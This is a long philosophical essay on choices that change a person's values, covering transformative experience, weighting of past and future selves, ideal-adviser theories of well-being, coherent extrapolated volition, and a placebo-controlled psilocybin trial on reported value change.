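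In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) objects that Paul's solution ignores too much. Someone who decides to discover the taste of durian eats the same mouthful as someone who decides to eat durian, so describing the choice differently doesn't change its outcomes. Paul can value the mouthful beforehand only because she counts the discovery and leaves out whether the fruit tastes good. A terrible experience can teach a person as much as a wonderful one. Pettigrew says one could just as well count only the moral value of an outcome, or only its beauty.

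Curiosity seems a particularly poor main reason to have a child. *Choosing to be changed* argues that people should often rely on their existing commitments instead. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows she cares about helping people in need, and that gives her a reason to go however it feels. Paul accepts that people can have such reasons, since her argument is only about choices that depend on what an experience will be like. This limit makes Paul's conclusion easier to accept, but it also means that Julia can decide without appealing to revelation.

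### What other people can tell us

People may also know more in advance than Paul thinks. Someone who has eaten red and green grapes has a fair idea of what a yellow one will be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling can teach a person something about parenthood. In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin argues that what an experience is like depends on facts a person can find out beforehand and on what she herself is like. A prospective parent can find out how little she would sleep, and she may already know how she copes without sleep.

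Paul replied that Harman may already have learned what parenthood is like, in which case becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. This reply protects Paul's claim but narrows it, because it no longer covers everyone who has a first child. Amy Kind suggests that the difference is one of degree, and that a person with a good imagination can work up from babysitting to parenthood. Her view fits the evidence that people forecast familiar experiences fairly well. But some experiences are still very hard to imagine, such as sight for someone born blind.

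A person may also know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look.

Parenthood doesn't suit everyone, but Pettigrew thinks that a similar method works. He treats the value of being a parent as one more uncertain fact, like whether an adoption agency will approve him. In his invented figures, parenthood is worth 10 to 10% of parents, 3 to 60% and −12 to the remaining 30%. Someone with no better information can use these shares as probabilities:

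0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should remain childless. She can work this out without having any idea what being a parent is like.

Paul thinks this would be a strange way to decide. She imagines Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one purely because the statistics favour childlessness. (The actual evidence Paul reviewed in 2015 was mixed, though many studies found lower average life satisfaction among parents with children at home.) In Paul's view, people who choose this way leave out their own perspective, so the choice isn't authentically theirs. Pettigrew replies that Sally would be using the statistics to learn what parenthood would be worth to her, unlike someone who copies the majority's moral opinions and has stopped asking what she herself thinks is right.

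Sarah Moss raises a different problem, that the figures may not apply to Sally. Suppose that among people like her, parenthood is worth −12 to only 20% of parents and 3 to 70%. The total is then 0.7 instead of −0.8, and she should have a child. She may not know which set of figures to use. But Pettigrew points out that a doctor has the same difficulty with a treatment that cures 98% of patients, because it may work less well for people like the patient she is treating. Sally has a reason to look for better figures, but her difficulty isn't special to transformative experiences.

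Testimony is less helpful when an experience changes what people want. The vampires' reports are some evidence that someone would enjoy her life after becoming a vampire. But Dracula's bite may have changed what the vampires enjoy, so she can't tell from their reports whether to choose a life she now finds repellent. Looking inside the mystery box doesn't change anyone's tastes, so it doesn't raise this difficulty.

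### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen some friends become parents and begin to value time with their children more than time with their friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes that someone in this position should think of himself as a group of selves with different values.

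His rule has two steps. For each way that things might turn out, a person first takes a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give to that outcome:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the values her successive selves give to the outcome, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. She then multiplies each average by the probability she now gives to that outcome, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

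Pettigrew uses only the chooser's present beliefs to set the probabilities, because all her selves want their beliefs to be true, and her present beliefs should already reflect everything she knows. Her selves share no such aim for their values, so her other selves could fairly complain if she consulted only her present values.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for her local council. Police work would leave her little room to direct herself, which she would find frustrating given her present values. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each job and assumes that her values would certainly adapt.

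| | Past self (weight 0.1) | Present self (weight 0.4) | Future self (weight 0.5) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 3 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.9 |

With these weights, Aneri should choose conservation. If she instead gave her future self a weight of 0.9 and her other selves 0.05 each, police work would score higher, 7.45 to 6.95.

She may also be unsure whether her values would adapt. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance they would, and that if they didn't, her future self would rate police work at 3, as she does now. With the weights in the table, police work scores 5.4 if her values adapt and 2.9 if they don't, so its expected score is 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 2.9 = 4.9. This makes conservation look even better.

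Aneri's decision depends heavily on the weights, which the formula doesn't supply. Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to set them. Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist shows why this is hard. The young man expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as no longer existing. He would presumably give his rich later self no weight. The formula allows this, but it doesn't settle whether he would be staying true to his ideals or being unfair to the man he will become.

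The formula also assumes that an 8 from Aneri the police officer means the same as an 8 from Aneri today. People's scales can shift, as the back-pain patient's did. Pettigrew suggests a way to match the scales of different selves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the success of such comparisons an open question. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people. That may be right, but anyone who rejects his rule must still decide how much Aneri's later values should count.

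### Acting on a value one only partly grasps

Paul's vampire acquires new values all at once, when bitten. Callard thinks many people change their values more gradually and on purpose, through what she calls "aspiration". Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur can't yet taste what makes a wine good. She can still have a provisional reason to take a class, because she has a faint idea of something worth appreciating and expects to understand it better as she learns. Callard calls this a "proleptic" reason.

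Aspiration can guide a choice between discoveries when curiosity can't. The wine student wants to appreciate wine in particular, so she has a reason to prefer the class to a silent retreat, even if she would learn just as much at the retreat. Callard thinks parenthood is often similar. A couple may spend years thinking about children and learning what they can, so that by the time they decide to try for a baby, they have already begun to change.

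An aspirant may not yet have the preference she is aiming for. The wine student may enjoy lemonade more than a fine Burgundy, and the class may form her taste for Burgundy rather than reveal it. Ruth wasn't an aspirant, because she went on the retreat only to please a friend. She would have been one if, during the year before, she had envied people who were content on their own and tried to become more like them by sitting quietly for ten minutes each morning.

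Aspirants can be wrong about what they are aiming for. Someone might join a cult because she dimly senses something valuable in it, and each month of membership might make her more certain. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends taking big decisions in small steps, such as living together before marrying, partly so that people can turn back. This is sensible advice, but some experiences can't be divided into small steps, and even a small step may change the person who decides whether to take the next one.

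### Consent to a treatment that may alter one's values

Doctors face this problem in psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin or LSD. Some studies report that such drugs can change people's values and personality. Villiger (2024) explains in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* that informed consent requires a patient to understand what she is agreeing to. She may not be able to if she can't imagine the experience and doesn't know what she will care about afterwards.

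Smith and Sisti, whose proposal Villiger discusses, think that patients can understand enough to consent. They would tell patients more about a drug than psychiatrists usually do, including that it may make them feel they have lost themselves and may make them more outgoing and open to new ideas. They point out that people can consent to marriage, a new job or ordinary psychotherapy without being able to fully imagine the results.

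Villiger agrees that consent is possible but rejects these comparisons. Relationships and psychotherapy usually change people slowly, so people can stop if they dislike what is happening. They can also leave a new job or move back to their old city. A single psychedelic session can change people in ways that are hard to reverse, and they have little control over it while it lasts. It is also harder to imagine. A future parent can draw on sleepless nights and time spent looking after other people's children, but few people have experienced anything like the loss of their sense of self. Villiger adds that doctors have special duties towards vulnerable patients, so valid consent may require more from a patient than from a couple deciding to have a baby.

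His own argument is based on what patients do know, which is that they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment offers an effective way to do so. A woman who has been severely depressed for ten years doesn't need to imagine the session to know that she wants to be rid of her depression. In 2015, McKinnon made a similar argument about gender transition. A person may not know what transition will be like, but she can still rationally choose it if she knows that the alternative is bad enough.

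This argument depends on good evidence that the treatment works, and when Villiger wrote, most of the results came from early-stage trials. The argument also wouldn't apply to a healthy person who wanted to take the drug out of curiosity, because she would have no illness to escape.

A patient who wants relief from depression may not want the other changes that come with it. UCSF's *Ethics of Psychedelic-Assisted Therapy* mentions clinicians' reports that patients whose basic beliefs have changed are happy with the new ones, but raises the question of how the same patients would have judged the change before treatment. Their approval afterwards doesn't answer that question. In 2019 Paul and Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people towards a choice while leaving them free to choose otherwise. As Pettigrew explains, a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only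 because it changed her values.

The worry is less serious if the drug session does little by itself to change people. *Transient or transformative?* argues that ethicists have overestimated how much the session alone changes them. If most of the change depends on what patients do in the following weeks, they may have time to notice and resist it, as they would in ordinary psychotherapy. But Villiger reports that psychedelics may make people more suggestible for some time after the session, which may make the change harder to resist than usual.

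The case for allowing consent seems stronger for seriously ill patients. Doctors already accept consent from people who can't know how an operation will turn out for them, and a patient can treat a possible change in her values as one more risk. Suppose a lifelong atheist with severe depression is considering psilocybin. Her doctor can't tell her what the session will feel like, but he can warn her that some patients come away with new beliefs about the nature of reality. She doesn't need to know how holding such beliefs would feel to judge whether she is willing to risk acquiring them. She may dislike the idea and still prefer it to another ten years of depression, or she may decide that the risk is too great.

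## Whether the experienced self is the better judge

Suppose the atheist takes the psilocybin and comes to hold a faith she is glad to have. She would have disliked the idea a month earlier, but she didn't yet know what it was like to believe. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought such experience gives people authority. To learn which of two pleasures is better, he would ask people who know both and take the one they prefer when they leave moral duty aside. *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* quotes a passage in which the majority decides if they disagree. By this test, Ruth's 70 should count for more than her 40, because she gave it after a week of silence as well as years of company.

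Mill knew that some people give up intellectual pleasures for cruder ones after trying both. He argued that they have usually lost the capacity to enjoy the intellectual ones because they lacked the time or opportunity to pursue them, so they no longer qualify as judges.

Later philosophers extended the test from pleasures to whole lives. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that "good" should mean what it is rational to desire. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt meant what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect her desires, drawing on logic, public evidence and the science of her day, but nobody tells her what she ought to value. If she wants to be a surgeon only because she imagines constant gratitude, she may stop wanting it once she pictures the job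 accurately.

Peter Railton's 1986 version adds an adviser. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) describes this adviser as an idealised copy of the person who reasons perfectly and knows all the facts, including her own psychology and every path open to her. What is good for the person is what the adviser would want her to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) discusses this as the "advice model". The adviser has to give advice rather than report her own wishes, because her needs can differ from the person's. An adviser who knows every street in Lisbon has no use for a map, but she would want Ruth to carry one.

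Applied to Ruth, the case for trusting the experienced self can be put as four premises:

1. What is good for Ruth is what she would want for herself if she were fully and vividly informed about the lives open to her.
2. She can't be that well informed about a life without first-hand experience of it.
3. One self could hold the experience of all these lives together and compare them.
4. That self would speak for Ruth.

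Railton relied on facts and a powerful imagination. The demand for first-hand experience comes mainly from his critics, who doubt that descriptions are enough, as Paul does about durian. *Against utilitarianism*, an online survey of this debate, reports an objection from Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like is itself a judgement of its value. The mystery box supports him, since people can know that looking inside is good without knowing what they will see.

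### Why information should give a preference authority

A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple, though he would love it if he tried it. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) uses these cases to show that what a person wants now can differ from what is good for them. Informed desires seem a better guide. They also tie a person's good to something in her, which *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) describes as a large part of the appeal of full-information theories. If her good had no connection to anything that could motivate her, it would be hard to see why she should take an interest in it.

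David Enoch objects that people who think desires make things good have no reason to prefer informed desires. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and the watch would never need repair. Enoch thinks that improving people's desires likewise makes sense only if what is good doesn't depend on those desires.

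Sobel replies with the example of an ice cream taste test. A careful tester cleanses the taster's palate, checks that she is equally hungry each time and varies the order of the flavours. The tester doesn't need to know her favourite in advance, because he is trying to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and there is a fact about how each one tastes to her. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. I find this a convincing answer to Enoch, but it only justifies giving people information that tells them what an option would be like.

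It also doesn't follow that an informed preference was there all along. On Sobel's view, pineapple would be good for the man who has never tried it, even though he doesn't yet want it. Ruth could therefore be right that solitude is good for her, even if she is wrong that she had always wanted it. Donald Hubin's alternative, which Sobel discusses, stays closer to what she told her friend. Hubin gives authority to what a person already wants for its own sake. If she gets something and it disappoints her, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake. On Hubin's view, a trial can reveal a preference, whereas a full-information theory can also give authority to a preference that the trial formed or changed.

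### Living every life in turn

Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, fifteen years before he answered Enoch. He took the need for first-hand experience seriously and asked how an adviser could get it.

An adviser might live the lives one after another, remembering each as she starts the next. But then she can't learn what the later lives are like for someone who hasn't lived the earlier ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as if it were her first. Campbell adds the example of President Kennedy's assassination, which would shock the adviser only the first time she lived through 1963.

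She might instead forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Amnesia lets her experience each life fresh, but she still has to compare them from some point of view, and the person she is advising has had several. Campbell asks whether we should idealise Susan at 5, at 20 or at 50. If we wait until the end of Susan's life, when she has the most experience, there are many possible older Susans, one for each way her life might go. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices.

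He also suspects that a being with all this knowledge would no longer value things as people do. Murphy (1999) quotes him as saying that the limits full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman with one career ahead of her may treasure it partly because she has given up the others. An adviser who remembers ten thousand careers might not see the point, and Sobel suggests that she might even pity her ordinary self enough to wish her dead. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses such worries as anthropomorphism, since an ideal judge needn't have human weaknesses. But a less human adviser is less obviously a version of Susan.

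Campbell answers by asking less of the adviser, who enters each life with amnesia, as many times as she needs, and says only how satisfying it feels from the inside. She compares the lives in pairs, and a life scores two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. The points deal with close calls. If she can't separate X from Y or Y from Z, but finds X clearly more satisfying than Z, then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1. Campbell expects every adviser to produce the same ranking, because the satisfaction belongs to the experience and not to the person who judges it afterwards.

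They agree, however, on the narrower point that ranking lives by how they feel doesn't show which one a person would choose. Campbell grants that someone's most satisfying life might be one in which he becomes a serial killer, and that his adviser might not want it for him. Ruth may care about her friends as well as her own satisfaction, so she might not choose the life that feels best to her.

Another reply, from a reader of *Against utilitarianism*, is that the theory doesn't need a complete ranking of lives. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for him, as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Many comparisons would still be easy, such as a second reader's example of Alice, who spends the only day of her life with a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by baboons. Allowing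 for incomparable lives seems to me the best defence against the problem of too many voices, but it helps least with the close decisions about parenthood or a career for which people most want an adviser.

### The same two lives in opposite orders

The same adviser, given the same facts, might answer differently depending on how she receives them. Velleman objects that a fact can be represented vividly in more than one way. A diagram and a film of an operation may both be accurate but affect a patient's wish to have it differently. He also points out that no human mind, as it is now, can know everything, so the adviser's mind would have to be altered, and different alterations might lead to different desires. Loeb adds that repetition can affect the result, since someone who goes through the same facts or experiences many times may become bored, bitter or indifferent.

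The order of presentation causes similar trouble. Campbell notes that a flavour may score lower after mint chocolate chip than after "Lima Bean Delight". Suppose Ruth's adviser samples ten years in a quiet village and ten years in a busy city. If she comes to each fresh, the village is worth 70 to her and the city 65 (the figures are invented). If she has just left the city, the village seems dull and drops to 40. If she has just left the village, the city seems loud and drops to 55.

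| How she samples the lives | Village | City | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village first, then city | 70 | 55 | Village |
| City first, then village | 40 | 65 | City |
| Average of the two orders | 55 | 60 | City |
| Amnesia between the lives | 70 | 65 | Village |

Suppose someone samples two lives and prefers whichever she sampled first. Reversing the order would reverse her preference, even though she would have lived the same two lives and know the same things about them.

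An experimenter would normally correct for this by averaging over both orders or by removing the effect of the earlier sample. The table shows that the two corrections can give different results. Averaging favours the city because city life spoils the village more than village life spoils the city. Removing both effects through amnesia favours the village.

The lingering taste of the last flavour is a nuisance when comparing ice creams, because the taster wants to know about the flavour itself, but the lingering effects of an earlier life may be part of what she needs to know when comparing lives. Ruth has spent twenty years going out with friends, so if she moved to a village she would arrive with a taste for noise and company. At first, 40 may be the accurate forecast for her, while 70 would be the forecast for someone who had never lived in a city. Ruth's forecast may rise if the dullness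 wears off after a year, but by then she has changed, and the adviser must decide how much weight to give Ruth when she arrives and how much to give her once she has settled in. Sobel's rationale of an accurate forecast rules out errors about each life but doesn't settle that weighting.

### Whether the informed self speaks for Ruth

Even an adviser who overcame all these difficulties might give advice that doesn't matter to the person she advises. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about, and that an "Ideal Advisor" may care about different things. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to feel for the friends to know fully how much this hurts them, and will then probably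 want her to be more tactful. But if the person herself lacks that sympathy, she may dismiss the advice, much as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to keep, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves the eater's tastes unchanged. To appreciate both lives from within, the adviser would have to become each kind of person in turn. Rosati thinks anyone so changeable would have no character of her own on which to base a preference between them.

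Campbell replies that nobody can taste chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, yet people compare them. That is a fair answer if the adviser is comparing how the lives feel, but a less good one for values. Someone who remembers enjoying strawberry can report the enjoyment accurately. But if she remembers being devoted to her neighbours and no longer is, she must decide whether the devotion was admirable or a waste of time, which she can't do just by remembering it.

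In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the worry about authority. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu counts those ideals among her motives. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to the more sympathetic adviser, but the problem remains if she has never wished it.

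The problem is smaller if the adviser knows less. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, but not to one who knows as much as the person herself could know. A version of Ruth who had spent a month in a cabin and another in a shared flat would have the same friends and much the same character. She couldn't say which of all possible lives is best, but she could advise Ruth about the coming winter, and Ruth would have good reason to listen. The more recent *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* likewise concludes that economists can rely on specific versions of such theories, while acknowledging that the theories face serious conceptual and practical difficulties.

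### A drug that people want once they have tried it

Addiction is a hard case even for the modest version. Suppose a hundred people have used heroin long enough to know it well, and eighty of them want to keep using it. If experience gives authority to a preference, most of the competent judges have chosen heroin. But many of the eighty may say they would get rid of the desire if they could.

Mill could disqualify judges who have lost the capacity for other pleasures. This is reasonable for a man who no longer enjoys food or his children, but the rule is hard to apply generally because most lasting experiences weaken some tastes. If Ruth can't enjoy a crowded party after her retreat, she has lost a capacity too, and someone must decide whether the retreat cured her of something or damaged her. People who love parties and people who love silence will probably disagree about that.

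Railton could ask what an addict's adviser would want him to want. If the addict already wishes that the craving would go away, an adviser who shares his other values will probably wish the same, even if she knows exactly how the drug feels. But Campbell sees no reason to rule out an addict whose mind would not change even if he were fully informed and perfectly rational. Campbell thinks it could still make sense to say that such a man is better off if someone forces him to stop, for the sake of his dignity or autonomy, even if he never appreciates it. Anyone who agrees must accept that some things are good for people whatever their experienced selves would prefer.

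People who have recovered know life both with the drug and without it, which makes their testimony valuable but may not make them better judges. They are a selected group, which leaves out users who were content to carry on and those who died. Their memory of the drug may also have faded, or craving may still colour it. Still, somebody who has never taken heroin can sensibly refuse it, because she has good evidence that it tends to make people want it, and many of those people tell her that they regret it.

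It would be strange to say that an addict's first dose revealed a craving he already had, since the drug produced it. This holds even though the craving can last for years and appears in people who took up the drug for different reasons. Unlike the unwilling addict, Ruth welcomes what she now wants. This counts in favour of her new preference, though a cult member may also welcome what he has come to want.

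### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). He meant, roughly, what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* spells out some of these conditions. People would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments at its speed, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The machine would then act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agreed. For example, nearly everyone might want it not to turn them into paperclips, but they might disagree about pizza toppings.

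CEV resembles an ideal adviser for the whole of humanity. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of this kind in 2012 as a promising approach to machine ethics, after arguing that human values are complex and hard to specify. An ideal-adviser theory is meant to define what is good for a person, so one clear wrong answer counts against it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* instead treats the extrapolation of a single person's wishes as a way for a machine to estimate what is of value to her. An estimate can be useful without being perfect, so it matters much less that no adviser could experience every possible first kiss.

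The problem of too many voices remains, because even an estimate needs a target. The same article proposes a parliament, in which the machine would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another. In Ruth's case, a parliament split equally between versions who had sampled the village first and versions who had sampled the city first would be deadlocked. If the city-first versions held two-thirds of the seats, it would choose the city. Whoever allocates the seats has to make much the same decision as Aneri did when she set the weights for her past, present and future selves.

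Under Yudkowsky's rule, the machine would have no agreed wish to act on if people were deadlocked. This sensibly stops it from imposing a verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice of method. But such a choice can also produce agreement. If every simulated Ruth samples the village first, they will all recommend it.

The condition that people grow up further together carries a similar risk. They might come to agree because they had learned from one another, or because they had drifted towards what others around them wanted, as the bidders in each of Tufano's vinegar markets seem to have done. If people in two simulations of humanity agreed among themselves, but on different values in each simulation, neither agreement alone would show what people really wanted. A machine could guard against this by running the extrapolation several times from different starting conditions and acting only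 on wishes that remained in every run.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines "idealizing subjectivism", the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The process might give her all the relevant information, let her imagine the facts vividly, remove her biases, or have representatives of different outlooks argue and vote until they reached a settled view. Carlsmith argues that these processes may give different answers. If Ruth knew every fact about solitude, she might choose the village, while a long debate among her possible selves might end in a decision for the city.

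Ruth can't settle the matter by asking her ideal self which process to use, because she would first need to know which ideal self to ask. She could reasonably choose the process that best fits her present values, but she would then be deciding which of her experienced selves to believe before having the experience. For this reason, Carlsmith warns against treating one's values as something for an ideal self to announce.

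His argument still allows for learning from experience. If every plausible way of informing Ruth would lead her to want more time alone, she has a strong reason to arrange it, whichever way is best. If different ways would lead her to want different things, she can still find out how well she sleeps in the village and how often her friends would visit. She will then have to choose, knowing that she might have chosen the city if she had been informed differently, without being mistaken about any facts.

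## Psychedelics and reported changes in values

Some people describe a psychedelic session as a way of finding out what matters. They report caring more about their families and less about money afterward, and they may say they had always known that family was more important. If they are right, a single session can help people recognize what they already value, which is part of what philosophers ask of an ideal adviser. But most of the evidence comes from surveys or from studies in which everyone took the drug, and neither can show how the same people would have answered without it.

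In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed a placebo-controlled trial of 89 healthy adults at King's College London. Thirty people took 10 mg of psilocybin, the drug in "magic" mushrooms, 30 took 25 mg, and 29 took starch in matching capsules. After 8 days and again after 85 days, they filled in the Life Changes Inventory, which has 50 items about how much a person's concerns have changed, each rated from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased).

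At day 85, the average score for overall change was 0.49 in the 10 mg group, 0.47 in the 25 mg group and 0.10 in the placebo group. A person who reported a one-step increase on half the items and no change on the others would score 0.5. The table gives the differences from placebo, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Difference from placebo at day 85 | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Overall change | 0.39 (0.21 to 0.57) | 0.37 (0.19 to 0.55) |
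| Concern for others | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.64) | 0.51 (0.25 to 0.77) |
| Concern with worldly achievement | −0.25 (−0.44 to −0.06) | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) |
| Self-acceptance | 0.51 (0.27 to 0.75) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Social and planetary values | 0.13 (−0.07 to 0.32) | 0.13 (−0.06 to 0.32) |
| Spirituality | 0.40 (0.12 to 0.68) | 0.37 (0.09 to 0.65) |
| Religiousness | −0.04 (−0.25 to 0.17) | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.24) |

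Both psilocybin groups reported more concern for others than the placebo group did. Only the 10 mg group reported clearly less concern with worldly achievement, but the two doses did not differ significantly on this or any other measure. The researchers made many comparisons, so one or two of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

After taking the capsules, the psilocybin groups' scores on a standard questionnaire of five personality traits changed no more than the placebo group's. Earlier studies of healthy volunteers had reported that psilocybin made people more open to new experiences. This trial's volunteers were already unusually open, averaging 34.4 points against a published norm of 26.5, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. People can also change what they care about without changing their personality, as when a conscientious accountant becomes a conscientious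 fundraiser.

### Asking people how they have changed

Suppose Ruth had joined the trial and taken 25 mg of psilocybin. The pattern on the carpet begins to move, so she knows she didn't get the starch placebo. She may also have read that psilocybin makes people kinder. Twelve weeks later, she fills out a form on whether her concern for others has increased since the session. To answer accurately, she would have to remember how much she cared about other people in the spring and compare it with how much she cares now, which is harder than answering from what she believes the drug does. Someone who took the placebo and felt no effect has little reason to report a change.

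Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge these problems and think participants very probably worked out what they had taken. People fill in the inventory only afterwards and report the change directly, so it has no baseline and, like the then-test, depends on their memory of their earlier selves. Researchers first used it with people who had come close to death, and nobody has validated it for psychedelics.

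Participants in the same trial also completed questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility, both before and after. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues note that the groups did not differ significantly on either. These questionnaires may be less sensitive than the inventory, or they may measure something else, since a person can care more about her neighbours without getting better at reading their feelings. But they overlap with parts of the inventory that did show a change, so some of that change may have been in how people saw themselves.

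The two doses could have given similar results either because psilocybin itself changes values or because people report change when they know they have taken it. A larger dose of a drug that changes values might be expected to change them more, but 10 mg may already be enough for the full effect. It is also quite enough to notice, so the two doses should give similar results if knowing is what leads people to report change. The researchers suggest comparing psilocybin with a much smaller dose or a different mind-altering drug, so that participants would find it harder to guess which group they were in.

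A few hours after taking the capsules, participants in the trial rated their "oceanic boundlessness", a blend of euphoria, spiritual feeling and a sense of unity. Among those who had taken psilocybin, these ratings correlated with overall change at 0.51 on day 8 and 0.31 on day 85. The researchers conclude that the experience accounts for part of the drug's effect. However, they assigned only the dose and not the experience, and someone who tends to give high ratings on every scale will report both a deeper experience and a bigger change.

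COMPASS Pathways, which makes this form of psilocybin, funded and sponsored the trial. Independent replication is therefore more important, although the paper reports several results that would probably disappoint a manufacturer.

### Being reminded of what matters

Average scores can't show whether people acquired new values or returned to old ones. Metastasio, Prevete and colleagues (2025), in *The phenomenology of psilocybin*, interviewed ten people and found both. Some said the experience had reaffirmed their values, and others said they had re-evaluated them. One had taken psilocybin in a clinical trial and several had taken mushrooms or truffles in Amsterdam, in some cases many years earlier. All ten had answered an advertisement for people with a meaningful psilocybin experience, so the study can't show how common either outcome is.

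After taking a psychedelic, a person may also say that she has remembered what matters to her. *Psychedelic unselfing* (Kähönen, 2023) discusses an interview study of 13 cancer patients who took psilocybin for anxiety. All of them said their priorities had changed, and the researchers wrote that patients came to "remember" what was most important to them. One patient said that people get carried away with work and paying bills and forget what life is about.

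Imagine a father who works most weekends. If asked in January, he would have said that his daughter mattered more to him than his job. During a psychedelic session in February, he thinks about her for an hour, and in March he stops working on Saturdays. He didn't learn anything from the drug that he would have denied in January. He still ranks his daughter above his job, but that ranking now has more effect on how he spends his Saturdays.

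According to Kähönen's *Epiphanies and aspirations* (2024), the philosopher Chris Letheby thinks psychedelics often work mainly by changing how a person knows something, rather than by giving her new knowledge. A participant in one study said that psilocybin had turned beliefs from something to think about into something to lean on. Letheby and Samir Chopra argue that the drugs may also give emotional force to moral beliefs that people hold but don't act on.

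This is a modest claim, and researchers could partly check it by asking people about their values before the session. The father's answer in January would be evidence that he already had the preference. But many people would say beforehand that they value family, health, nature, honesty and their work. If a drug makes one of these values more vivid than the others, it may change how people rank values they already held.

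### Less attention to oneself

Kähönen offers an explanation of why so many people report caring more about others, nature and spiritual matters. It begins with salience, his term for how important something seems at a given moment. People usually find things salient when those things affect their own plans, reputation or comfort. This focus is useful, but it can crowd out everything else.

He borrows the word "unselfing" from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. In her example, she is looking out of a window, brooding over some damage to her prestige, when she notices a hovering kestrel. For a moment she attends only to the bird. When she thinks about her injured pride again, it seems less important.

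On Kähönen's account, a psychedelic can do the same thing more powerfully, in three stages:

1. The drug weakens a person's ordinary sense of self, so her own concerns take up less of her attention.
2. Other things begin to seem important in their own right, such as a friend's troubles, a forest or the fate of people she will never meet. She also judges her choices in a wider setting. A job that looked good because of the salary may look worse when she thinks about what the company does to a river.
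3. Some of these things remain important to her after the drug has worn off and become part of what motivates her.

These are mostly the values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls self-transcendent, which include care for people close to oneself and concern for humanity and nature generally. Schwartz contrasts them with self-enhancement. Kähönen stresses that each stage makes the next possible but does not guarantee it. Someone may lose her sense of self for an hour and feel nothing in particular about forests or strangers, or be deeply moved by a forest and forget about it within a month.

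Some evidence supports Kähönen's account. In seven of the 15 studies he reviewed, researchers found a statistical link between value changes and experiences such as awe or the loss of a sense of self. The correlations with oceanic boundlessness in the London trial also fit the account, but other results from that trial fit it less well. At day 85, both psilocybin groups reported a small increase in social and planetary values, which are close to what Schwartz means by concern for humanity and nature. However, this increase was not significantly larger than the change in the placebo group. One of the largest increases was in self-acceptance, which is about oneself. The ratings of the drug experience also did not explain why people cared less about worldly achievement, although a weaker sense of self ought to have that effect. Kähönen could reply that people who accept themselves have less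 reason to think about themselves, but the trial didn't test this.

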